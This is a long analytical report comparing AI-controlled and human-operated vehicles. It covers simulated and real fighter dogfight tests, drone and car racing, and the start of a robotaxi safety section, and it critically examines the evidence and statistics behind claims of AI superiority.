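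Lockheed trained these programs to favor near-term rewards by reducing the value of a reward by 1% for each step of delay. At 50 steps a second, a reward 1.4 seconds away counted for half as much as an immediate one. The program that chose among the others took longer steps, so the equivalent delay was about seven seconds. This may be long enough for a gun fight, but a missile can take half a minute to reach its target.

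Heron left more of the tactics for the agent to discover. Ben Bell, Heron's lead machine-learning engineer, said the team "didn't try to combine any kind of expert systems", according to Tech Monitor. Falco trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents, which had different rewards and ways of controlling the aircraft. This was meant to keep Falco from learning to beat only one kind of opponent. Lockheed published its reward formulas, but Heron's may have been quite different.

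Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the final, gives two popular figures for Falco's experience: "billions of dogfights" and the equivalent of 30 years of flying. They cannot both be right, because 30 years is less than a billion seconds. The article also mentions at least 4 billion "training examples", which were probably moments of flight rather than whole fights.

### Why head-on attacks worked

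Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent and stay there, but Falco often won by flying straight at its opponent while aiming at it. If each jet flies at 300 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks from 3,000 feet to 500 feet in about 1.3 seconds. A pilot who needs a quarter of a second to correct his aim loses about a fifth of that time.

Quick reactions were only part of the explanation. Bell credits Falco's success to smoother control. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many of its rivals seemed to do so 50 times. When Falco and Lockheed's faster agent flew at each other, both did damage, but Lockheed's lost because its aim kept slipping outside the one-degree limit for fractions of a second.

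Pope and colleagues found that Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots than Falco in the final, but from farther away, where each shot did less damage. Inside 800 feet, it tended to break off and prepare for the next pass while Falco kept attacking. The engineers had given the aircraft ten times their normal health during training so that the agent would get more practice at shooting. They suspect that this taught it to prefer a good position later over immediate damage, and so to lose fights it had nearly won.

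Falco often finished these fights with little health left. When Lockheed's agent survived the first pass, it generally gained the better position. A small change in the damage rules might therefore have changed the tournament's winner. A real aircraft so close to destruction from cannon fire might also be unable to keep fighting.

### How the rules affected the match

The match was an unusually fair test in that both sides had the same aircraft and weapon and anyone could watch it live, but several other conditions favoured the software.

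Both aircraft had only guns, and the simulation did not model shells. Ammunition was unlimited, so the match does not support Asia Times' conclusion that an AI-piloted fighter could destroy a fleet with only a few rounds. Damage was also instant, whereas a real pilot has to aim ahead of a target crossing his path because shells take time to arrive. This simplification matters less for head-on attacks, because the target stays nearly in line with the gun.

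Perfect information probably helped Falco more. At 500 metres, a 9-metre error in the opponent's position would spoil a one-degree aim. DeMay and colleagues call perfect information unrealistic, and Lockheed's engineers planned to add imperfect information to their later simulations. APL tried to give Banger the same data. His headset showed the opponent's distance, height and closing speed, and a symbol pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view. But he still had to read the displays and move the controls in response.

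Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in a chair with replica controls. He felt none of the force of a hard turn, so he could not tire or black out as he might in a real F-16. But fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality, and GTRI (2020), the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the agents, suggests that the result might have been different in a more familiar setting.

The simulation also left out two safety rules for training flights. One forbids pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other, a distance that two jets flying at each other can cover before either pilot reacts. The other forbids gun attacks from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out head-on shots. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely violated these limits.

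These rules would not apply in a war, but Banger said they had given him habits that Falco could exploit. He was uncomfortable flying where he might hit something. This part of Falco's advantage might shrink if pilots practised head-on attacks in simulators. Some of it would remain if the AI-operated aircraft had no crew, because its owner could accept a risk of collision that a pilot would not. A remotely piloted aircraft would have the same advantage.

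Banger's one advantage was that he could learn during the match and Falco could not, but he had only ten minutes to find a weakness. In the fifth fight he took the combat down towards the minimum altitude. Heron's agents had earlier flown too low in almost half of their defensive situations, but the company had since worked to fix this. Banger survived the first passes by manoeuvring hard up and down as well as sideways, and lasted longer than before, but he still lost.

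Javorsek described the result as a win "in this limited environment". Banger could not avoid the gun fight by firing a missile first, staying at a distance or calling for help.

### What five wins can establish

Under the rules of the contest, Falco's true win rate against Banger was probably much higher than 55%, the low end of the range calculated earlier from the five straight wins alone. Falco won most of the fights quickly, and a nearly equal opponent would have been unlikely to lose five in a row that way.

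Adding Lockheed's five wins gives ten wins in ten fights, which raises the lower limit to 74%, or an exchange ratio of about 2.9. This assumes the two agents are equally good against people, which is doubtful because Heron beat Lockheed 16–4 in the final. Even the 20 fights of the final are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a wide range of win rates for Heron against Lockheed, from about 56% to 94%, or an exchange ratio of 1.3 to more than 16.

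These figures account only for luck within a match, not for a pilot who finds a flaw in the AI agent and exploits it repeatedly, as people later did against a superhuman Go program.

Lockheed's engineers ran the same agent on different graphics processors and found that its outputs differed by about one part in a million. Over many steps these differences grew, and some were enough to turn a win into a loss. The engineers dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Luck of this kind is a good reason not to read much into a single fight, though it does not show that the agent would have won less often on average.

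### Missiles, partial information and teams

Later research has removed some of AlphaDogfight's simplifications. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a free simulator for combat beyond visual range. The simulator models radar detection and a limited supply of missiles (six per F-16 in its speed tests), and allows up to ten aircraft on each side. Tan works at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, so the paper is a first-hand source on Chinese military research, though it concerns training methods rather than contests with pilots.

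An agent in BVR Sim chooses how to change heading, height and speed, and whether to fire. Ordinary flight-control software moves the controls, and another part of the simulator picks the target. In the supplied scenarios the agent decides every 0.4 seconds, which is longer than a person's simplest reactions take. Sun and Tan consider this fast enough for long-range combat, which supports the earlier calculation that reflexes matter much less at a distance.

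Better missiles may matter more than faster reactions, and a human-operated fighter could carry them too. In one simulated shot at a target 30 kilometres away, an improved guidance method cut the missile's flight from 36 seconds to 28. The eight seconds saved are more than 30 times a pilot's reaction time, though Sun and Tan treat the result only as a rough check of the simulator.

In BVR Sim, an agent trained only on the F-16 won an average of 45.5% of its fights in four types of aircraft it had never flown, after engineers adapted the flight controls to each type. That is respectable without retraining, but far from dominance. BVR Sim's opponents are scripted programs or other learning agents, so the figure does not measure how the agent would do against people.

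In team combat, each aircraft also has to decide which part of the fight to join. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained agents for three-against-three battles, with F-16s and slower A-4s on each side. The program flying each aircraft received data only about that aircraft and the nearest enemy. A second program, called the commander, received data about two enemies and one friendly aircraft, and sent the first program a command to attack, seek a better position or flee.

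The battles used only cannon because the long range and guidance of missiles could defeat the purpose of a close-range fight. This was a sensible choice for studying dogfights, but it limits what the results can show about air combat as a whole. The cannon was also very powerful, with a range of 3.5 kilometres, almost four times that of AlphaDogfight's, and an 80% chance of destroying an aircraft in its firing zone at each step of the simulation. If each step was the hundredth of a second used in the flight model, fewer than one aircraft in a hundred would survive in that zone for three hundredths of a second.

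*Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reported an 80% win rate for a learned commander in battles of ten against ten. The enemy aircraft were also AI-operated, but they chose at random among attacking, seeking a better position and fleeing, with fixed probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The result shows that the learned commander chose better than chance, which is a low standard compared with an experienced pilot leading a formation.

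Even comparisons between AI agents are hard to interpret. Greco (2026), in a thesis on close-range air combat, writes that learning methods are difficult to test systematically and compare fairly in this domain. A win rate depends on the opponents, starting positions and weapon rules that each group of researchers chooses, so Selmonaj's 80% and Sun and Tan's 45.5% do not show which agent is better.

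Selmonaj and colleagues have built a simulator cockpit in which people can fly with or against their agents, but they report no results from such fights. Of these programs, only ALPHA is known to have fought people in simulated missile combat.

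## Flight tests of AI-controlled fighters

Falco, the agent that won AlphaDogfight, fought in a simulator that supplied exact data and put nobody at risk. A real fighter has noisy sensors and controls that lag, and a collision could kill people. Since December 2022, AI agents have flown real fighters in the United States and Sweden, sometimes against an aircraft with a pilot aboard. The best of these tests come closer than any simulation to showing whether AI-operated fighters would defeat human-operated ones, but nobody has published a score from them.

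### The X-62A dogfights

After AlphaDogfight, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moved to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Engineers can program the X-62A to handle like other types of aircraft. An AI agent can also command it as if it were the simulated aircraft the agent trained on, as a Lockheed Martin engineer explains in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. A safety pilot on board can disconnect the agent at any time.

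In the first flights, in December 2022, AI agents fought simulated aircraft with simulated weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The agents came from three companies (EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI) and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that had run AlphaDogfight. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, which developed Falco, in 2021. DARPA had planned to start with smaller aircraft but went straight to a full-size fighter, which saved a year or more.

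The team made 21 test flights between then and September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, and pilots could switch from one agent to another in the air.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for about two weeks. These were the first within-visual-range engagements between an AI agent and a person in full-size fighters. For safety, the agents began with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, and finally flew nose to nose with the F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, probably their combined speed. At that speed they would have met in 1.1 seconds. According to Defense News, the agents started some engagements at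 a disadvantage, and the two pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over.

In some ways this was a very good test of the literal claim that AI-operated aircraft would defeat human-operated ones. The aircraft were closely related, both had people aboard, and the opposing pilot could make his own decisions. The AI side had no advantage from a lower price, greater numbers or an airframe capable of maneuvers too violent for a human body.

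But the two sides probably did not have equal information. As late as May 2025, the X-62A did not use real sensors or face "non-cooperative adversaries", according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a military test pilot. The agents must have learned the F-16's position in some other way, perhaps by radio from the F-16. The human pilot had to keep the X-62A in sight while turning hard. If the agents received accurate positions, they had an advantage that an enemy would not give them in a war.

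The safety rules may have hurt the agents more. A speaker in DARPA's video, quoted by TWZ, says the agents never broke the training rules, which forbid the close head-on attacks that won Falco many of its fights. Falco's 5–0 result may therefore not carry over to these fights.

### Why officials withheld the score

Officials refused to release the number of wins and losses, citing "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, also said that asking who won didn't capture "the nuance of the testing", because the main purpose was to show that people could test AI agents safely in air combat. He and Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said only that the agents had performed well.

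The Air Force might want to keep the results secret to hide how good the agents were if they won easily, or to hide their weaknesses if they lost. The tests therefore cannot count as AI victories, although articles about them often imply that they were.

Even the full record would be hard to interpret. The team flew several agents, kept changing them and deliberately started some fights from unequal positions, so a single win rate would mix very different contests. Showing an exchange ratio near 100 would also take about 300 straight wins, and the team probably flew far fewer fights than that.

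Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TWZ that his company's fighter pilot software wins 99.9% of its engagements. He didn't name the opponents or say whether the fights took place in simulators. A rate of 99.9% requires at least a thousand fights, which the X-62A's 21 flights could hardly have included, so the figure almost certainly comes mainly from simulation, where the opponents may have been other programs.

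Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024 as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). He later judged that the software matched the best pilots, which is the closest thing to a public result from the tests.

### The gap between simulation and flight

Agents usually perform worse in a real aircraft than in the simulator where they trained. Engineers call this the sim-to-real gap. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behavior that works only because the simulator is slightly inaccurate.

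A small difference between simulated and real controls can make an AI agent miss in a gun fight. In a 9 g turn at 250 m/s, an aircraft's nose swings through about 20 degrees every second. If the real controls respond a tenth of a second later than the simulated ones, an agent that has not learned to allow for the delay will aim about 2 degrees off, twice the error that AlphaDogfight allowed for a hit. More practice in the same simulator would not help, because the simulator does not include the delay.

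The X-62A team found a gap between simulation and flight but has not said how large it was. After the first flights, Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He still spoke of gaps after the 2023 dogfights. The 100,000 changed lines of code do not measure the gap either, because engineers also change software to add features or prepare for a new test.

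The team could correct problems quickly. Valpiani told Defense One that engineers had uploaded changes while the X-62A was waiting to take off. Software has an advantage over people here, because a correction that works in one aircraft can be copied to every other aircraft of the same type. A human pilot can adapt during a fight, but then has to teach the other pilots. In a war, however, the developers would first need to find out why their aircraft were losing. They might have few recordings of the fights, and they could not have a manoeuvre repeated as they could in a test.

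The most detailed public account of the sim-to-real gap comes from Have Remy, a 2025 project in which Lockheed Martin and students at the Test Pilot School taught agents to dodge missiles. They first trained dozens of agents in simple simulations whose conditions varied at random. An agent trained on many slightly different versions of an aircraft is more likely to cope with the real one, provided that reality falls within the range it has practised. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five of them reached the X-62A.

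They made about six flights that autumn. According to Aerospace America, the crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent then tried to evade a simulated missile. The crew took over again once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) says that the simulated missile came from the ground, so the agent was not flying against an enemy pilot.

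The agents mostly flew as the crew expected from the simulations, such as by rolling upside down and pulling hard or weaving from side to side. Sometimes they flew nothing like fighter pilots. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away instead of banking left and pulling. The maneuver lifted the crew out of their seats. James Wang, a flight test engineer aboard for one of the tests, called his flight "extremely nauseating".

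An unfamiliar manoeuvre might surprise an enemy, or it might be a mistake that the simulator didn't penalise. Outsiders can't tell which without data on how often it worked. Pilots tend to avoid pushing the nose down hard because the human body tolerates it poorly, so part of the benefit would come from removing the crew, which could let the aircraft use such manoeuvres more freely.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and claims "robust sim-to-real transfer". Air Force participants agreed that the agents' skills had carried over, but they did not publish how many missiles the agents dodged, and they said that some scenarios had made escape impossible. There is fairly good evidence that the aircraft behaved roughly as predicted, but it is very little evidence of whether an agent would survive more missiles than a pilot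 would.

Designers can also reduce the gap by giving an agent less to control. Defense and Munitions describes flights with the University of Iowa in which a Lockheed agent flew a small L-29 jet against a virtual enemy by choosing the jet's heading, speed and altitude. An ordinary autopilot can turn such commands into control movements, so the agent depends less on an exact model of the aerodynamics. This arrangement suits long-range combat better than a gun fight.

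The enemy is harder to simulate than the aircraft. Errors in the simulated aerodynamics stay much the same from one flight to the next, so engineers can measure and correct them, but a human opponent may change tactics because the old ones have stopped working. An agent's safe transfer from simulation to a real F-16 therefore does not show that it could handle a pilot who behaves unlike any opponent in its training.

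Valpiani told Breaking Defense that no process existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning, partly because engineers may be unable to understand how the software makes decisions (*In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*). The lack of a process could delay the use of AI-operated fighters, but it would not affect how well they fight.

### Intercepts with a real sensor

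In April 2026 the X-62A flew with a real sensor, Lockheed's Legion Pod, instead of simulated target data. The pod, which detects other aircraft by their heat, tracked a T-38, and an AI agent used the data to steer the X-62A towards that jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The T-38 had a pilot, according to AIN's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-controlled Fighter Intercept* (2026).

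Using a live sensor was progress because the earlier contests gave the AI perfect information, which was one of their main weaknesses. Data from such a sensor can be noisy and incomplete. Each turn the X-62A makes also changes what the sensor can detect, so one bad decision can make the next one harder. According to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, the pod also let the X-62A follow the T-38 without switching on its radar, which an enemy might notice. A human pilot could use the same pod, so this stealth isn't specific to AI control.

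Neither Lockheed nor the Air Force said whether the T-38 was allowed to fight back or try to escape. The official descriptions suggest that it was not trying to win. Lockheed says that the agent flew to "a tactical intercept position", meaning a good place from which to follow or attack, and mentions no real or simulated weapons. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, calls the T-38 an airborne target. Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* calls the intercepts practice. The T-38 is an unarmed trainer and no match for an F-16, so a human pilot in the X-62A would also have been very likely to win.

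A predictable target is reasonable in an engineering test. If the T-38 had fought hard and escaped, the team might not have known whether the cause was the sensor, the agent or the pilot's skill. New Atlas makes a similar point about laser weapon tests, in which engineers may program a target drone's path in advance to check one part of the system at a time.

Lockheed reports 27 intercepts but not the number of attempts, so the agent's success rate is unknown. If it never failed, 27 successes would show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 89% of the time under the same conditions. The rate could be much lower against a pilot who hid in cloud, released decoys or turned to attack.

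The Air Force has also begun to convert ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling one in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where testing had been under way since at least June. The programme, called VENOM, uses a conversion kit that lets an agent control the aircraft and its sensors without changes to the fighter's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch the agent on or off.

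DARPA reported no opponent and no combat results from these flights. They matter mainly because the Air Force will have several test aircraft instead of one, so it can try out teams of AI-operated fighters. The next stage will focus on combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform and whether people could trust it in the confusion of a real war. He had good reason to promote the technology, so his caution deserves some weight.

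### The Gripen E trials

Saab, the Swedish manufacturer of the Gripen E fighter, has concentrated on long-range combat from the start. In June 2025 it announced trials with Centaur, an AI agent made by Helsing. RBC-Ukraine's *Saab протестувала власні ШІ-агенти в керуванні винищувачем Gripen E* reports that the trials began with three flights and that Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the whole project. According to FlightGlobal's *Saab hails AI agent trial as BVR game-changer for Gripen E*, Saab claimed to be the first in the world to use an onboard agent in engagements beyond visual range. Flying such engagements does not show that Centaur beats human pilots.

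In November 2026 Saab announced more trials, using its own agents instead of Centaur. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that an agent controlled a Gripen E by itself in combat scenarios beyond visual range. NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, a weaker source that cites FlightGlobal, reports that the agents also practised attacks on air defences.

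Saab's announcement omits most of the details needed for a fair comparison, including who or what the opponent was, whether it was real or simulated, any score, and whether the pilot had to approve each shot. The Gripen E has a single seat, so that pilot was presumably also the safety pilot. Saab says it "validated" the agent's long-range combat ability in flight but does not state the standard it used, so readers cannot tell how good the agent had to be.

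The trials show that an AI agent can fly a fighter that is already in military service. The X-62A is a unique research aircraft, whereas Saab says it can install new AI software on the Gripen E without a special test aircraft. Saab expects the software to be in operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. This timeline may be optimistic, since Saab has an interest in selling both the fighter and the software.

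Long-range combat also needs different skills from a dogfight. The operator has to judge when to fire, how long to keep tracking the target and when to turn away from an incoming missile. Practice in thousands of different situations may improve these judgements. Saab's agents have accumulated millions of hours in simulation. Peter Nilsson, who heads the company's advanced programmes, has said that one hour of simulated training could equal a billion hours of human flying, according to UA.News' *Saab unveils AI agents for future aviation projects*.

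No human pilot could approach either figure. But simulated hours measure practice, not skill, and an AI may learn less from a billion hours against an inaccurately simulated enemy than from a few hours against a real one.

### Uncrewed fighters that fly with crewed ones

Air forces plan to keep people in control of missions while software does more of the flying, rather than simply replace each pilot with an AI agent. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will fly without crews and choose many of their own manoeuvres but take direction from crewed fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Saab is developing similar aircraft.

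In 2024 TWZ reported that the US programme wanted hundreds or even thousands of these relatively cheap aircraft, at first mainly for air-to-air combat. Their numbers could matter even if each one fought badly. Suppose ten crewed fighters each brought two drones, each half as effective as a fighter. If losses fell evenly on both types, the combined force would be six times as strong as the ten fighters alone under Lanchester's square law. An enemy would need 24 or 25 similar fighters to match it.

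Most of that gain comes from having 20 more aircraft, and remotely piloted drones could provide it too unless an enemy jammed their links. Software would also help if each fighter crew had to direct several drones at once.

Two uncrewed fighters outside the United States have fired air-to-air missiles in tests. The Australian MQ-28 shot down a drone. In November 2025 the Turkish Kızılelma used its own radar to fire a Gökdoğan missile at a target drone beyond visual range. A drone that can carry and fire such missiles could threaten a crewed fighter.

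But these tests are weak evidence about AI control. The Kızılelma's radar tracked the target, and the missile had its own radar to guide it at the end of its flight. Those steps are also automatic when a crewed fighter fires this kind of missile. People in another aircraft or on the ground could do the rest, which is choosing the target, approving the launch and manoeuvring into position. Calling either aircraft "autonomous" doesn't establish whether people or software did those things in these tests. A target drone also doesn't defend itself like a fighter pilot, so even a shot that software controlled from start to finish would not be a win against a human-operated aircraft.

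The table compares the main tests. "Not stated" refers to the developers' announcements.

| Test | Opponent | Sensor data | Weapons | Human role | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Simulated | Simulated | Safety pilot aboard | Agents flew the aircraft; no score |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Probably position data from outside the aircraft | Practice fights only | Two pilots aboard, who never took over | Officials withheld the wins and losses |
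| X-62A, Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Simulated missile | Simulated | Simulated missile | Crew chose the scenario and took over afterwards | Skills carried over from simulation; no evasion rate |
| X-62A, April 2026 | Crewed T-38; freedom to fight back not stated | Real infrared sensor | None mentioned | Safety pilot aboard | 27 intercepts; number of attempts not stated |
| VENOM F-16, June–July 2026 | None mentioned | Not stated | None mentioned | Pilot aboard, who could switch the agent off | Agent controlled the aircraft; no combat result |
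| Gripen E with Saab's agents, announced November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; presumably pilot aboard | Saab called the ability "validated"; no score |
| MQ-28 missile test | Drone | Unconfirmed | Air-to-air missile | No crew aboard; control of the shot unconfirmed | Drone shot down |
| Kızılelma missile test, November 2025 | Target drone | Own radar | Gökdoğan missile | No crew aboard; control of the shot unconfirmed | Successful missile launch |

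## Races and everyday transport with human and machine drivers

Racing is the cleanest public test of whether AI would beat a person in the same vehicle, because the vehicles can be almost identical and a clock measures the difference. Race organisers want publicity, so they publish the times, whereas outsiders cannot check how the US Air Force's AI agents fared against human pilots. However, races leave out weapons, and the racers usually know the course in advance.

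### Swift against three champions

In 2022 an autonomous drone called Swift raced three champions of first-person-view racing, in which pilots steer drones by radio while watching live video from them through a headset. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the course, designed by a professional pilot, as a 75-metre lap through seven square gates. The first drone to complete three laps won. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the pilots had a week to practise.

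Swift had to work out its own position from a camera and a motion sensor. One program tracked its movement by following features in the video and adding up the accelerations and rotations that the sensor measured. This method accumulates errors quickly at high speed, so a neural network also picked out the corners of the gates in each image. Because Swift had a map of the track, it could calculate its position from a gate's apparent size and angle. A Kalman filter, a standard method of combining uncertain measurements, used these position estimates to correct the accumulated error.

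A second neural network received the drone's corrected position, speed and orientation, and the location of the next gate. It then set the drone's total thrust and rotation speed, the same commands that human pilots give.

The researchers trained this second network in a simulator by reinforcement learning. If *d* is the distance to the centre of the next gate, the main reward at each step *t* was proportional to

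*d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ,

so the network gained by getting closer. It also gained by keeping the next gate in view and controlling the drone smoothly, and it paid a penalty for hitting a gate or leaving the course. A hundred million steps of practice took 50 minutes on one workstation.

To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, the researchers then flew the drone around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They compared the recordings with the simulator's predictions and with Swift's own estimates, added the differences to the simulator, and trained the network for another 20 million steps. In simulated tests with realistic errors, Swift could complete a lap, but three rival methods could not. The correction requires little flight time, but it works only for a particular drone on a particular track.

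Swift won 15 of its 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. If the races were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Swift's true win rate is 39% to 79%. If Swift and the human pilots were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five. The result is impressive engineering, but a win-to-loss ratio of 1.5 does not support the idea that the human pilots were defenceless.

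Only two of Swift's ten losses were because it was slower. It lost four other races after colliding with its opponent and four after hitting a gate. Human pilots could carry on after a crash if the drone still flew, but the researchers had not trained Swift to recover. Swift also had no data on its opponent's position. Human pilots with a clear lead could slow down to reduce the risk of a crash, while Swift flew just as fast whether it was ahead or behind.

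Some of Swift's advantages came from running on board the drone. Its motion sensor measured accelerations that a remote pilot cannot feel, though a pilot in a cockpit would. Swift also needed only 0.04 seconds to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with an average of 0.22 for expert pilots. At the track's top speed of about 22 metres per second, a drone travels about four metres in the 0.18-second difference. The human pilots had faster cameras, which sent 120 images a second compared with Swift's 30.

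Reflexes account for only part of the difference in lap times. Swift left the starting podium 0.12 seconds before the pilots on average, about a quarter of its half-second lead over the best human time. It gained more in tight turns. In one diving half-loop, the pilots were faster at the beginning and the end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that people plan only as far as the next gate, while Swift had learned in training to give up a little speed early to gain more later.

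### The Abu Dhabi drone races

In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) made the task harder for the software by allowing each AI-operated drone only one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. The drones had no outside help in finding their position, even during preparation, and the teams could not measure the track precisely. Each race was two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres across.

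A team from Delft University of Technology won both the time trial for AI teams and the knockout tournament against people. According to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), this was the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition. The drone's control network, which sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second, grew out of the agency's earlier research. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) traces that research to methods for landing spacecraft. The Delft team varied the simulated drone's properties at random, many of them by 40% or more, much as the Have Remy project varied its simulations for the X-62A. Swift's developers had instead used recorded flights to correct their simulator.

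The Delft drone beat three world champions in a row. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, but neither opponent recorded a finishing time. Neither side recorded one in the final, so the drone presumably won by getting farther. The results are therefore better evidence of who avoided crashing than of how close the racers were. The two beaten semi-finalists, both human, later raced each other and finished in 19.14 and 19.71 seconds, which suggests that the drone was also a good deal faster. Two other AI-operated drones lost to people in the quarter-finals without finishing.

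The Delft researchers could get faster flights by accepting more risk. Their most cautious network completed 88% of 43 flights, but its best time was at least 23 seconds. A network that could finish in about 17 seconds completed five of seven flights. They chose their fastest network to race the human pilots. A similar choice would make sense for cheap attack drones, because losing a few more of them might be acceptable, but much less sense for a fighter.

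The drone coped well with damaged data. In one flight it completed the course even though interference had corrupted half of its images, and in another it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image before it crashed. But it could not detect other drones, and in a separate race among four AI-operated drones it caught up with the slower machines, flew into one and finished third.

Later results were less favourable to AI. *On Your Own* (2025), from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, compares the institute's drone with a human pilot. The pilot recorded 5.04 seconds and the drone 5.60. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the institute's racing team, TII Racing, set the fastest time in the A2RL contest for AI-operated drones, 12.032 seconds. The team then met the South Korean champion Minchan Kim in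 a best-of-nine match.

Kim won 5–4. DroneDJ (2026) reports that he was leading the deciding race when the AI-operated drone clipped a gate and failed to recover. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that he had been waiting for the drone to make a mistake. This tactic made sense if the drone, like Swift, took the same risks whatever its opponent did.

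In the races with published scores, the best AI-operated drones and the best pilots look roughly equal. The software tends to be faster over a clean lap, while people are better at coping with rivals and accidents. An AI won in 2025 and a human in 2026, but this does not mean that the software got worse, because the teams, pilots and formats were different and a 5–4 score could easily have gone the other way.

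### Full-size racing cars

Software has beaten people in the racing game *Gran Turismo*, but professional drivers are still faster in real full-size cars. A2RL uses the SF23, a single-seat car that teams have converted to drive itself. At the end of 2024, the cars were about ten seconds a lap slower than Daniil Kvyat, a former Formula 1 driver, at the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi. A year later the gap was 1.5 seconds, according to Auto.cz's *Stroje dotahují závodníky v časech na kolo. Něco jim však chybí*. The article doesn't give the lap times, and the two gaps are comparable only if both years used the same track layout.

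The gap between AI and human drivers has also narrowed in student racing. In the skidpad, a German student contest that tests steady cornering, AI-operated cars were 70% slower than human drivers in 2019 and less than 7% slower by the end of 2025.

The A2RL cars react only slightly faster than elite drivers, in about 0.28 seconds compared with 0.33, according to Auto.cz. At 250 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 3.5 metres in that time difference. Swift's reaction-time advantage over its opponents was more than three times as large, perhaps because a car has much more data to process than a drone. Each A2RL car carries seven cameras, four radars and three lidars, which measure distance with lasers.

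In September 2026 the league held its first race outside the United Arab Emirates, at Imola in Italy. *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* (Maher, 2026) describes its cars by then as "just a few seconds off human pace". The gap was no smaller than the one reported from Abu Dhabi a year earlier, but Imola was new to the teams. They had practised on a digital copy of the track and then had ten days of testing there. *A2RL’s first international race brings autonomous thrills to legendary circuit* reports that engineers could watch the cars' data during the race but could not send the cars instructions.

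Only AI-operated cars took part in the A2RL race at Imola, so it did not test them against human drivers. Kinetiz won by almost 11 seconds after 12 laps, according to Al Zaabi (2026) in *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut*. Two of the other four cars collided, and a brake fault forced the reigning champions to retire. Michael Sonderby, who runs an Abu Dhabi company that makes autonomous vehicles, told Al Zaabi that fast decision-making remained the biggest challenge.

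For now, this is evidence against the strong claim, at least for cars. AI may soon be faster over a single lap if the gap keeps closing, but racing close to an opponent is a separate skill.

### Robotaxis

Traffic records allow much firmer conclusions about rare mistakes than races do, because they compare software with ordinary drivers over millions of miles, rather than with champions over a few minutes. The best data come from Waymo, an American company whose robotaxis carry passengers with no driver aboard.

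The most important independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Companies had to report even slight scrapes to the government, but people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police, so the researchers counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Across all the companies, that was 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged.

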